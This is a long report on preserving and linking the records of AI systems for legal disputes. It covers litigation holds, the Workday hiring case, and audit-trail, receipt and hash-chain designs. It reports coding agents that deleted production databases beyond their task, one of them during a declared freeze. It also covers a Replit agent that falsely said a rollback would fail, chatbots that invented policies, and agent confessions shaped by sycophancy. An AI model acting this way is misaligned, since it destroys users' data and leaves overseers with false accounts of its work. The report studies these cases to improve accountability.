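US courts expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. Its lawyers then issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop routine deletion. If the company loses electronic records it should have kept, a federal court can order steps to repair the damage. The court can tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only if it finds that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A model provider that has never heard of a dispute has no reason to issue a hold, so it keeps deleting records after 30 days.

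The New York Times and other newspapers obtained a far broader hold in their copyright case against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025 the court ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data", according to OpenAI's June objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the logs even if users deleted them or they were due for routine deletion. Days later the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

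According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, along with API customers who had no zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API requests under ZDR, which left no text to preserve. Although the lawsuit concerned newspaper articles, the order would also have preserved a CV-screening vendor's requests from that summer if the vendor used the default settings rather than ZDR.

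OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October the company said it would keep storing some data from April to September, but that it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Only a small legal and security team can open the stored data, and only to meet legal obligations, so a vendor could not get an old request back just by asking.

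### The fight over 20 million chat logs

Preserving logs does not give anyone access to them, so the newspapers had to litigate separately for access. In July 2025 they asked for a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, and the newspapers accepted. In October OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample on 7 November and that District Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

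Judge Stein held that the court did not have to choose the least burdensome method. He concluded that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the data adequately protected users' privacy. Conversations that did not reproduce any articles were also relevant, because they could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. The same reasoning could help people harmed by other products. If a vendor argued that its CV screener was accurate for nearly everyone, a claimant could demand other candidates' records to test that.

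Such a sample is of little use for reconstructing one output. OpenAI held tens of billions of logs, so even if the total was only 20 billion, the sample contained one conversation in 1,000, and it didn't identify the users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out API and business customers. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

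In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of conversations, which made them unsearchable. They also accused it of misdescribing a store of logs that were already searchable and free of identifying details. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) summarise the accusation as hiding important evidence. These are one side's allegations, but they give future claimants a good reason to ask for records in a searchable form.

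### Mobley v. Workday

The closest real parallel to the candidate's case is a US lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers. Derek Mobley alleges that its screening tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability. When he sued in 2023, he had his rejection emails but no access to Workday's records. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* recounts that the court let part of his case proceed because his allegations made automatic rejection plausible. He alleged that he was rejected at the screening stage for more than 100 jobs, and that some emails arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application.

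In May 2025 the court allowed Mobley to bring his age claim together with other applicants aged 40 and over. It later required Workday to identify customers that had switched on the AI features of HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. To get the applicants' data, the plaintiffs also had to establish which company controlled it.

Their lawyers were slow to ask the employers for the data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that they had received a customer list on 7 October 2025 but had sent no subpoenas (legal demands for evidence from outsiders to the case) by mid-January. They asked the court to make Workday produce the data instead, but Magistrate Judge Beeler refused on 29 May 2026.

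A US company must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". Beeler found that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday had a legal right to obtain its customers' data on demand. Favro, in *AI Governance*, describes contracts that required Workday to keep the data confidential unless the law required disclosure, and let customers go to court to stop disclosure. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) adds that the customers owned the data and that Workday stored each customer's data separately. But *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that some of the third parties the plaintiffs had already subpoenaed replied that Workday should supply the data. The judge encouraged the parties to work out a solution together.

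A model provider could try the same argument, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also give customers ownership of inputs and outputs. The argument would probably be weaker for abuse monitoring logs, which the provider makes for its own purposes and can read under its own rules. The ruling rests on particular contracts and does not bind other courts. An employer can avoid the problem by securing a contractual right to get its applicants' complete records from the vendor on request.

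### Can lawyers keep prompts and tests secret?

Beeler also let Workday withhold its tests for bias. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the tests. Other courts have refused to protect AI records that lawyers had little to do with. Favro cites *United States v. Heppner* (2026), in which a criminal defendant could not withhold 31 documents he had generated with Claude, and a 2025 ruling on a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs in the OpenAI copyright litigation.

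In the candidate's case, the vendor's ordinary log from day 0 would therefore probably not be privileged. But if the vendor's lawyers had its engineers rerun her request 100 times after she complained, the vendor might be able to keep the results secret, even if 97 runs produced the same mistake. She would need the original request so that her own expert could repeat the test while the model was still available.

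### California's four-year rule

California employment regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025 require employers to preserve data from automated decision systems for four years, far longer than the EU requires. This covers both the data about an applicant that went into the system and the results that came out. The request and the answer about the candidate fit that description well, whereas a vendor could argue that the EU AI Act does not require its log to include either.

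The rule is weaker in practice because the employer may never have received the request that the vendor's software built. A vendor that screens applicants for an employer may count as its agent and have its own duties, but a company that supplies only the model probably does not. An employer in California should therefore have the vendor export the full record or keep it for four years. CDF Labor Law warns that saving only application forms is not enough, and that a court or agency may draw conclusions from the absence of data on how a tool affects different groups.

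California's employment discrimination law may also protect applicants in other states. *Workday likely must face employment discrimination claims on AI tools* (Swift, 2026) reports a tentative ruling to that effect in Mobley's case. Even if that view prevails, the record-keeping rule would not automatically apply to every employer in the country.

### Whom the candidate should ask, and when

In the EU, the candidate's best chance of getting the records is to write to the employer early and name the ones she wants. The dates below assume that the AI Act applies to the product and that the employer rejected her on 10 January 2028.

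| When | Whom to ask | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 February (day 30) | Employer | Preserve all records of her application and pass this request on to the vendor and the model provider |
| By 24 February (day 45) | Employer | A copy of the extracted CV text, the request, the answer, the score, the cut-off and the recruiter's notes, with an explanation under the GDPR and Article 86 |
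| After 24 March (day 74), or 24 May if the employer extends the deadline | Data protection authority | An order to the employer, the vendor and, if it still has data, the model provider |
| Well before 10 July (day 182) | Market surveillance authority | An investigation that secures the vendor's logs |
| Well before 10 July (day 182) | National court, if she has a legal claim | Whatever order national law allows to preserve and disclose the evidence |

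Only the request before day 30 is likely to save the model provider's ordinary log, and even then the provider may have no duty to comply. By day 45 the applicant should concentrate on the vendor's copy. A letter that only calls the rejection unfair would not start the GDPR's one-month deadline, so she should ask explicitly for her data. She should also ask the employer to restrict processing of her data instead of deleting it, and she should keep her own copy of the CV file and the rejection email.

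In California she would have more time, because the employer would still have to hold its data on day 200 and for more than three years after that. But her grounds for obtaining the data would be narrower. To get it through discovery under the state's employment discrimination law, she would need a discrimination claim, and she might not have one if the software simply overlooked her licence.

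## Cases in which the parties could not explain what a system did

Even a candidate who obtains every record may not find out why the model overlooked her licence. In some real disputes, nobody had made the record that would have settled the matter. In others, one party had the record, but the people who needed it could not see it. In still other cases, everyone knew what the system had done, including the exact command, but could not tell why.

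Several of the cases fit more than one of these descriptions. In most of the cases, someone eventually established at least part of the cause.

### Records that nobody made

A harm that leaves no record seldom becomes a public case, because the person affected can hardly prove that an AI system was involved. *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a complaint on the user forum of Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, describes something close to such a harm. The customer, denseflux, asked an agent, apparently Railway's own, to install a second program beside a live application. According to denseflux, the agent mistakenly connected the new program to the live database, which overwrote the data. The customer's cheap plan did not include backups.

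Railway's support bot answered that the company does not restore data after "user-initiated actions", while the customer called the loss an agent error. Both descriptions are defensible, since the customer gave the instruction and the agent chose the settings. A log that recorded whether a person or an agent made each change would at least have shown which changes were the agent's. The forum lists the question as solved, so the customer may have recovered the data.

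*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is much better documented, but the airline did not submit a record of its chatbot's conversation, and it is unclear whether it had one. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused Moffatt a refund.

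In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia decided a claim about an answer from the airline's chatbot. Moffatt's evidence of the chat was a screenshot. Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision does not identify who built it, who ran it or whether it used a language model. In February 2023 an employee had admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot's words were misleading, and had written that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. An update would have protected later customers but made the original answer harder to reproduce.

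Nobody established why the chatbot gave that answer. Moffatt needed to show only that the statement was wrong, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that relying on it had caused a financial loss. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Missing evidence about its contract and its prices hurt Air Canada's case. The airline argued that its tariff excluded the claim but did not submit the relevant part, so the defence failed. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers inferred that any such evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted about $380 per flight, the figure Moffatt reported from a phone call. He drew no such inference about the chatbot, so the case only weakly supports the idea that tribunals will penalise companies for missing AI logs.

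Customers of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, also had their own copy of a false answer in April 2025. Some had complained that switching devices logged them out. Fortune reports that "Sam", an AI support agent, replied by email that this was expected under a new login policy, but there was no new policy. The customers had Sam's emails and Cursor knew its own policies, so the error was easy to establish without any record from the model. The job candidate has no copy, because the output about her goes to the employer.

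### Records that one party kept to itself

Houston's school district rated its teachers with a statistical system from the software company SAS, which treated the method as a trade secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could lead to their dismissal. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify, so the court never decided whether any particular score was wrong.

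In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the weekly hours of home care for disabled people, and many of them lost hours. During a lawsuit, their lawyers questioned the people responsible for the system and learned that the software had mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy. The state and its vendor had possessed the software all along without noticing these errors. Because the software gave the same result each time for the same data, an expert with full access had a good chance of finding an error. Hosted language models lack that advantage because their answers to the same input vary.

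A company can also hold the relevant records and be unable to use them. In August and September 2025, customers complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The customers had the bad answers and Anthropic knew how it had configured its servers, but Anthropic's privacy controls limited when engineers could read conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic said this kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the faults (quoted in Willison, 2025).

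Anthropic eventually found three overlapping faults. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describe them.

| Fault | Effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August |
| Misconfigured servers | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained errors | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
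| Compiler error | The software sometimes dropped the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests |

The compiler error was especially hard to investigate. It could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before and after it, or on whether engineers had debugging tools turned on. The same prompt might work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic never reproduced the error on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution, so Sonnet 4 likely had the error, but this is unproven.

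The routing error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon Bedrock it peaked at 0.18%. If a vendor had screened 1,000 CVs with Sonnet 4 in that worst hour, roughly 160 would have gone to the wrong servers at the overall rate, compared with about 2 at Bedrock's peak rate. A misrouted request did not necessarily get a bad answer, and the vendor could not tell from the published rates which CVs to check. Because the rates differed so much between platforms, a vendor's log should name the platform as well as the model.

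Customers learned of the faults in stages. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 on 9 September and added Opus 3 on 12 September. The full account of 17 September confirmed that Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had also produced corrupted text about three weeks earlier. By 9 September, a log kept for 30 days would no longer have contained the first misrouted requests, so a deployer that wanted to recheck its oldest answers needed its own copies.

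Privacy was only one reason for the slow diagnosis. Anthropic's tests were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company did not run them continuously on the systems that served customers. It also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent infrastructure changes. When complaints rose on 29 August, engineers did not immediately link them to a routine change made that day. More access to conversations would probably have helped, but it is unclear how much.

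Outsiders have even less access. Casar (2026), a US congressman, complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he requested about three security incidents, so nobody outside the company could test its assurances about safeguards.

### Known actions without a known cause

Anthropic had almost everything an investigator could want in March 2026, when users began to report that its coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. It had written the agent's software and it ran the models, but it could not reproduce the problem at first. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

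- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning.
- On 26 March, it introduced a fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for more than an hour.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25.

The fault in the second change had passed several code reviews and automated tests. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from Anthropic's staff, who needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A model provider that reruns a customer's request on its own internal version may therefore get a better result than the customer did. The length limit had also looked harmless through several weeks of testing. One test showed a 3% drop only when Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests.

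None of the three changes affected the API, so a product like the CV screener would have been safe. Anthropic says that users made the diagnosis possible by sending specific, reproducible examples. Finding the causes took both the users' good records of the symptoms and Anthropic's code.

The cause is harder to find when the harm comes from a single run of an agent. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database (the live data) of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking and payment software to car rental firms. Railway hosted the database. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account.

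According to Crane, the agent was working in the staging environment, a separate setup for tests, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for an API token, a code that works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a command that deleted a storage volume in nine seconds.

| Company | Role | What it could record | What it made public |
|---|---|---|---|
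| PocketOS | Deployer | The conversation with the agent, its own project rules, the files on its machine | The command, a timeline and the agent's explanation |
| Cursor | Maker of the tool | The full prompt, settings and tool calls | No known statement on the case by late April |
| Anthropic | Model provider | The requests and answers, with the hidden reasoning, if it stored them | No known statement on the case by late April |
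| Railway | Database host | The API call, the token's permissions, the backups | The command, the permissions and the recovery |

The entries for Cursor and Anthropic are based on *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Tom's Hardware had not seen a statement from either company when the data was recovered.

The agent's action is not in dispute, because Railway published the same command. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's software treated the command like any other request with a valid token. The command contains the token and the volume's ID, but nothing that identifies the sender as an agent or gives a reason. Railway's log of the call could therefore prove the deletion but not show why the agent made it.

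The token's access made the deletion possible, but Crane and Railway agree less about why it had that access. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and writes that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes. He complains that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab answers that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious and made it easiest to create one with more access than the work required.

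They also differed about the backups. Crane believed that all recent ones were gone, and he restored a three-month-old copy. Railway found that the deletion had made its backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and it had recovered the data by 27 April. For about three days, the customer's best evidence about the extent of the damage was wrong.

The agent's choice is still unexplained. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says where the agent got the volume's ID, which could show whether it had mistaken live storage for test storage. Crane quotes the protections that Cursor advertises but does not say whether his settings required a person to approve commands. Investigators could probably find both answers in Cursor's records. With the full prompt and tool results, they could also rerun the task many times against a dummy version of Railway and count how often the agent tried to delete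 something.

A technical cause did emerge in a similar case in September 2026. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, a Windows feature that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another. A program that deletes through a junction can erase files outside the folder it is clearing. An engineer can test this explanation by setting up the same junctions on a spare computer.

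In the best-known earlier case, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. Replit supplied the agent and hosted the data. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit was then using the same database for previews, testing and production. This technical cause explains how an agent doing development work could reach live data, but not why it ran a destructive command during a freeze.

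Lemkin's evidence was his conversation with the agent, which he published in screenshots. Recovering the data could have put that evidence at risk because, under the rollback rules that The Stack quotes, restoring a project to an earlier point also reverts the context of the AI conversation. Copying the conversation before restoring anything would be safer for anyone in his position.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced new safeguards. According to Replit, its agent now reads production data through a read-only copy. Railway introduced a 48-hour delay for all deletions through its API. Both measures are sensible and make a repeat much less likely, whatever the agent's reasons were. But they also mean that a company can fix the problem and satisfy its customers without ever investigating the choice that caused it.

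### An agent's "confession" as evidence

Both agents generated explanations when their users demanded them. Cursor's agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. Replit's agent, according to Tom's Hardware, wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. Crane and many headline writers treated the Cursor agent's text as a written confession.

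A language model asked to explain a harmful action generates its explanation from the conversation so far, including the user's angry question, rather than from a memory of the act, as a person could. That conversation normally contains the commands, their results and the rules, so the model can often list these correctly. Its account of why it generated a command is much less trustworthy. In Anthropic's experiments with hints, even the reasoning text that models wrote before answering often omitted what had influenced them, and an account written after the damage deserves less trust still.

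The model's earlier reasoning may no longer be available to it. Anthropic says Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier edits and tool calls. In the sessions affected by the March 2026 fault, the software discarded it at every turn. If a user had then asked why the agent had changed a file, the model would have had to infer the reason from the change itself, as an outsider would. Its answer might have sounded as confident as one based on the recorded reasoning. The fault was limited to Anthropic's own products and ended on 10 April, so it did not cause the PocketOS deletion.

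The PocketOS text is still useful if investigators check it one statement at a time.

| Statement by Cursor's agent | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The full conversation |
| It had not read Railway's documentation | The log of its tool calls |
| It had broken a rule against destructive commands | The exact wording of the rule |
| It had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment | Reasoning text from before the deletion, or repeated runs |

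The rule, as the agent quoted it, bans destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API. The deletion surely went against the purpose of the rule, but the quoted words don't cover it. Crane concludes that the agent admitted breaking every safety rule it had, but on this point the agent admitted more than the rule it quoted supports. The agent also called the deletion irreversible, but Railway reversed it.

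Replit's agent made a more dangerous mistake when it told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He then recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025), but he might have given up on it if he had believed the agent. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up the claim or not known about the options. His company, SaaStr, later pointed out that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks, which makes the second explanation plausible.

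The tone of such texts is also weak evidence. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* notes that agents run on the same obsequious models as consumer chatbots. A model that tends to agree with its user will probably accept blame from a furious one. Investigators could test this by replacing the deletion with a harmless action in an otherwise identical conversation, then asking the model the same accusing question. If it still confessed to violating all its principles, the original confession would be worth very little as evidence.

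Companies' accounts of an agent's motives need the same scrutiny. Abdelwahab writes that the agent had decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. That may well be right, but Railway had the API call and not the agent's conversation. It was interpreting Crane's story, and it had its own reasons to shift attention to the agent.

Outputs can still be useful evidence. Moffatt's screenshot was excellent evidence because the dispute was about what the chatbot had told a customer, and the screenshot showed exactly that. An agent's explanation of a deletion is equally good evidence that the agent gave that explanation, but it only suggests possible causes of the deletion to investigate.

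### Why the public cases are a poor sample

Crane and Lemkin had unusual advantages. Both ran companies, could reach a large audience on X and saw the damage almost immediately. Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. A rejected job candidate may not suspect for weeks that anything went wrong, and then has only an email as evidence, as Derek Mobley did when he sued Workday.

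The recent cases concern coding tools and customer service, partly because users there can see the output or the damage for themselves. In hiring, health care and insurance, the person affected usually learns only the decision, and the companies treat the rest as confidential. The shortage of well-documented cases in those industries is therefore poor evidence that their systems make fewer mistakes.

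Most of the accounts are also one-sided. Crane wrote his about 30 hours after the deletion, when he had already contacted lawyers and his customers were rebuilding their bookings by hand. Railway recommended its own tools for AI agents in its reply. Anthropic's two accounts are far more detailed than what most companies publish, but Anthropic chose what to include, and nobody outside the company could check them against its logs.

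The AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of harm from AI, classifies PocketOS as the deployer and bases its entry on three reports. At least one of them, from Tom's Hardware, relied on Crane's post, so the reports are not three independent confirmations.

The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. In Crane's post, however, the 30 hours refers to his wait to hear whether Railway could recover the data, and by then his customers were working again from the old backup. Railway had restored the missing data by 27 April, the date of the OECD's entry.

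## Ways to join the two sets of records

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway had a log of the command and Cursor probably had the conversation that led to it, but nothing in the command linked the two records. A vendor's log and a model provider's log can have the same problem. Engineers have proposed several ways to match such records and to detect later changes to them. These proposals don't settle which company should keep which records, or who should pay.

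### A shared request identifier

The simplest link is a code that the model provider and the deployer both store with the same request. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, the API returns a code with every response, and OpenAI recommends that customers log it. Customers can also attach their own code to a request, which OpenAI logs for many endpoints. If the connection fails before the response arrives, support staff can use the customer's code to check whether and when OpenAI received the request.

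In the CV case, the vendor could generate a random code for each request and record the matching candidate and step in its own database. One code per candidate would not be enough, because when the licence register is checked, one CV leads to two requests. The code should not contain the candidate's name, because that would spread personal data for no benefit.

Anthropic's API also returns a unique identifier with every response. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* explains that customers who use its platform through AWS receive two, one for each company's support team. AWS's identifier also appears in CloudTrail, a log of activity in the customer's account, but only if the customer has configured CloudTrail to record requests to the model. A vendor that saved only one identifier could have trouble getting help from the company that issued the other.

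A matching identifier is good evidence that two entries concern the same request, but not that either entry is accurate. It is useful only while both entries exist, and the model provider's entry is normally gone by day 200.

### A common format for logs

Investigators who have both logs also need to know what each field means. OpenTelemetry, the standard Anthropic uses for its export, sets out names for the parts of a model call in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The conventions include separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that answered, so a log in this format could reveal a switch to a fallback model. Other fields hold the response identifier, the temperature, the seed and the numbers of input and output tokens.

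Most of these fields are optional. Every record of a model call must contain the type of operation and the provider's name, but the response identifier and the answering model are only recommended. Software that follows the conventions should not save instructions, inputs or outputs unless someone turns this on, because they are often large and sensitive. A vendor that accepted the defaults might therefore have a token count for the candidate's request but no CV text. An unusually low count could be a sign that a page was missing, but nobody could check which one.

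For live products, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the log. This is a sensible answer to the privacy objection. But the project had planned but not yet defined a common reference format, so two companies could both follow the conventions and produce references that each other's tools cannot read.

The conventions are also still changing. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident records of AI agents' work, notes that they had no numbered release by late August 2026 and that the field for the provider's name had changed. A vendor can handle these changes by recording which version of the conventions it used. The fields also leave out any text that the model provider adds, which is harder to make up for.

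### Signed receipts from the model provider

Even a well-organised vendor log is only the vendor's account of what happened. A signed receipt would add a statement from the model provider that the vendor could not have forged.

Such a receipt relies on two standard tools, a hash and a digital signature. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and in practice any change to the text gives a different one. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. For each request, the provider would hash the text it received and the answer it returned, add the time and the model version, sign the result and send it to the vendor.

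The vendor would store the receipt with the full text. On day 200 an investigator could hash the stored text and compare the result with the receipt. If the hashes matched, neither company could credibly claim that the candidate's request had contained different text. The provider would not need to keep the CV, so receipts would work even under zero data retention (ZDR). But if the vendor had deleted the CV text, nobody could recover it from the receipt.

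*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a detailed design in which every service that an AI agent calls signs a receipt for the call. The receipt contains hashes of the input and output, the time, and whether the call succeeded, failed or was refused. A service can add its own fields, which could include the model version. If the register of licence holders also issued receipts, one marked "error" would show that the lookup failed on day 0. Neither the vendor's database nor the model provider's log could prove this independently.

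Creating the receipts takes little computation, so processing time is a weak objection to signing. In laptop tests with a simulated version of the public log where Sello publishes its receipts, each 467-byte receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time to create. At that rate, a model provider answering a billion requests a day would need about five such processor cores running continuously. This estimate leaves out sending the receipts over a network and managing the keys.

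*Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) describes a design in which software on the agent's own side signs a receipt for each external call. The signature protects the record against later changes, but a faulty or dishonest agent system could still sign a false account. For this reason, Figuera gives the signing key to the service being called.

A signature proves who made a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. A model provider could sign the wrong version by mistake, or to hide a substitution. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for requests that pass through several companies, deliberately claims only that a trusted company signed the link between a request and an output. It can also cover changes that intermediaries made to the request. If a model provider used it to declare its own additions, the vendor could at least learn that the model had received text different from what the vendor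 had sent.

Special hardware could provide stronger evidence of which model and inputs produced an output. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a protected processor that hashes the model's weights at startup, then signs a statement binding the model, system prompt, input and output together. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) considers a similar certificate for each output, which a user could check against a public register of audited systems. It warns that the extra computing would limit the method to a few critical systems, and that providers may change their models more often than auditors can examine them.

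For many disputes, an ordinary receipt with enough detail would do. In 2025, a routing error at Anthropic sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A receipt with only the model's name would have been accurate, but it wouldn't have shown which requests were affected. If it had also identified the server configuration, customers could have found those requests by searching their own files.

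Anthropic already signs the blocks of an answer that hold the model's reasoning. When a customer sends a block back to continue a conversation, Claude 5.1 and later models check whether anything before it has changed. In principle, an investigator could resubmit a stored conversation to test whether anyone had edited the earlier messages. This is far from a receipt that outsiders can check, but it suggests that signing is practical at a large provider's scale.

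The main obstacle is that services have no reason to issue receipts. Figuera puts the adoption of Sello in 2026 at zero and does not claim to have solved the incentive problem. A model provider that signed a receipt for every answer would mostly be creating evidence for claims against itself, so large customers or legislators would probably have to require them.

### How a hash chain detects changes

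Companies can also protect their own logs with a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the previous entry's hash. Suppose the candidate's CV has three pages, the vendor's software loses one, and the log has three entries. Real systems use long hashes, but a simplified chain could start from 10 and, for each new entry, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the entry and keep the last two digits.

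| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pages sent to the model: 2 | 7 × 10 + 2 = 72 | 72 |
| 2 | Score returned: 58 | 7 × 72 + 58 = 562 | 62 |
| 3 | Cut-off applied: 60 | 7 × 62 + 60 = 494 | 94 |

After the complaint, someone at the vendor changes the 2 in entry 1 to a 3 to hide the missing page. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 73, but the stored hash is 72. If that person replaces the stored hash too, the hash of entry 2 should be 69, but the stored one is 62. Deleting entry 2 would also be detectable, because entry 3 would then follow directly from 72 and its hash should be 64.

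An employee who controls the whole log can also recalculate every hash. The new chain, 73, 69 and 43, is consistent, so only someone with a copy of the old final hash, 94, can tell that the log has changed. The same is true if the employee deletes entry 3, since the first two entries still form a valid chain. The vendor should therefore send its latest hash to an outsider regularly, perhaps to the employer every evening.

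The chain cannot show that an entry is missing if nobody wrote it. The file converter might have warned that page 3 was unreadable without the vendor's software logging the warning, and the hashes would still be 72, 62 and 94. The chain also cannot show that an entry was false from the start. If the software had counted the pages in the original file instead of the pages it sent, it would have written 3 on day 0, and the chain of 73, 69 and 43 would have passed every check.

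A receipt from the model provider could expose that false entry. Its signed hash would match a stored request with only two pages of text, whatever page count appeared in the log. Receipts could also help reveal missing entries. If the provider numbered each customer's receipts and the vendor had 811 and 813 but not 812, an investigator would know to ask about the gap.

### A proposed audit trail and its software

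*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) combines several of these ideas. It focuses mainly on what an organisation did with a system over time: which version it used, what it changed and who approved the change. Existing tools often record the technical changes, while the approvals remain in emails.

Their design has three layers:

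- The capture layer consists of small programs that report events such as a test, a new prompt template or a triggered filter. Staff add approvals, exceptions to the usual controls, and formal statements, for example about licensing.
- The storage layer puts the events in order in a log that accepts additions but reveals changes, for example through a hash chain.
- The use layer lets auditors check the chain, filter events by model or deployment, and export what they need.

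Every event has the same basic fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, and codes for the model, the dataset and the deployment. No basic field identifies an individual request, so the vendor would have to put the request identifier in the free-form details. The trail could then show which prompt template was in use when the software screened the candidate, and who had approved the template.

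Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers to link the records of organisations that will not share their raw logs. The model provider would publish the address of an entry in its log along with a few non-sensitive facts, such as the model version and the hash of a file. An auditor could then confirm that the vendor's record referred to that entry without reading the provider's confidential data. If the provider deleted the entry after 30 days, the pointer would still prove that the entry had existed, but not what else it contained.

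The accompanying Python library, `llm-audit-trail`, is free for anyone to use and adapt. It records training runs, registers datasets and adds a component to a web service to log a hash of each request and response. Staff enter approvals from the command line. The library writes everything to one file, starts the chain with the word "GENESIS", and has a function that reports the first entry whose hash is wrong.

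The library shows that a programmer can build the basic parts. Ojewale and colleagues provide a short sample log and describe how a trail would help in two invented cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and an assistant that drafts medical notes. They report no trial in a working organisation, no measurement of the extra computing load and no test of pointers between two companies. They also write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but with a simple chain this requires a copy of the last hash stored outside the log.

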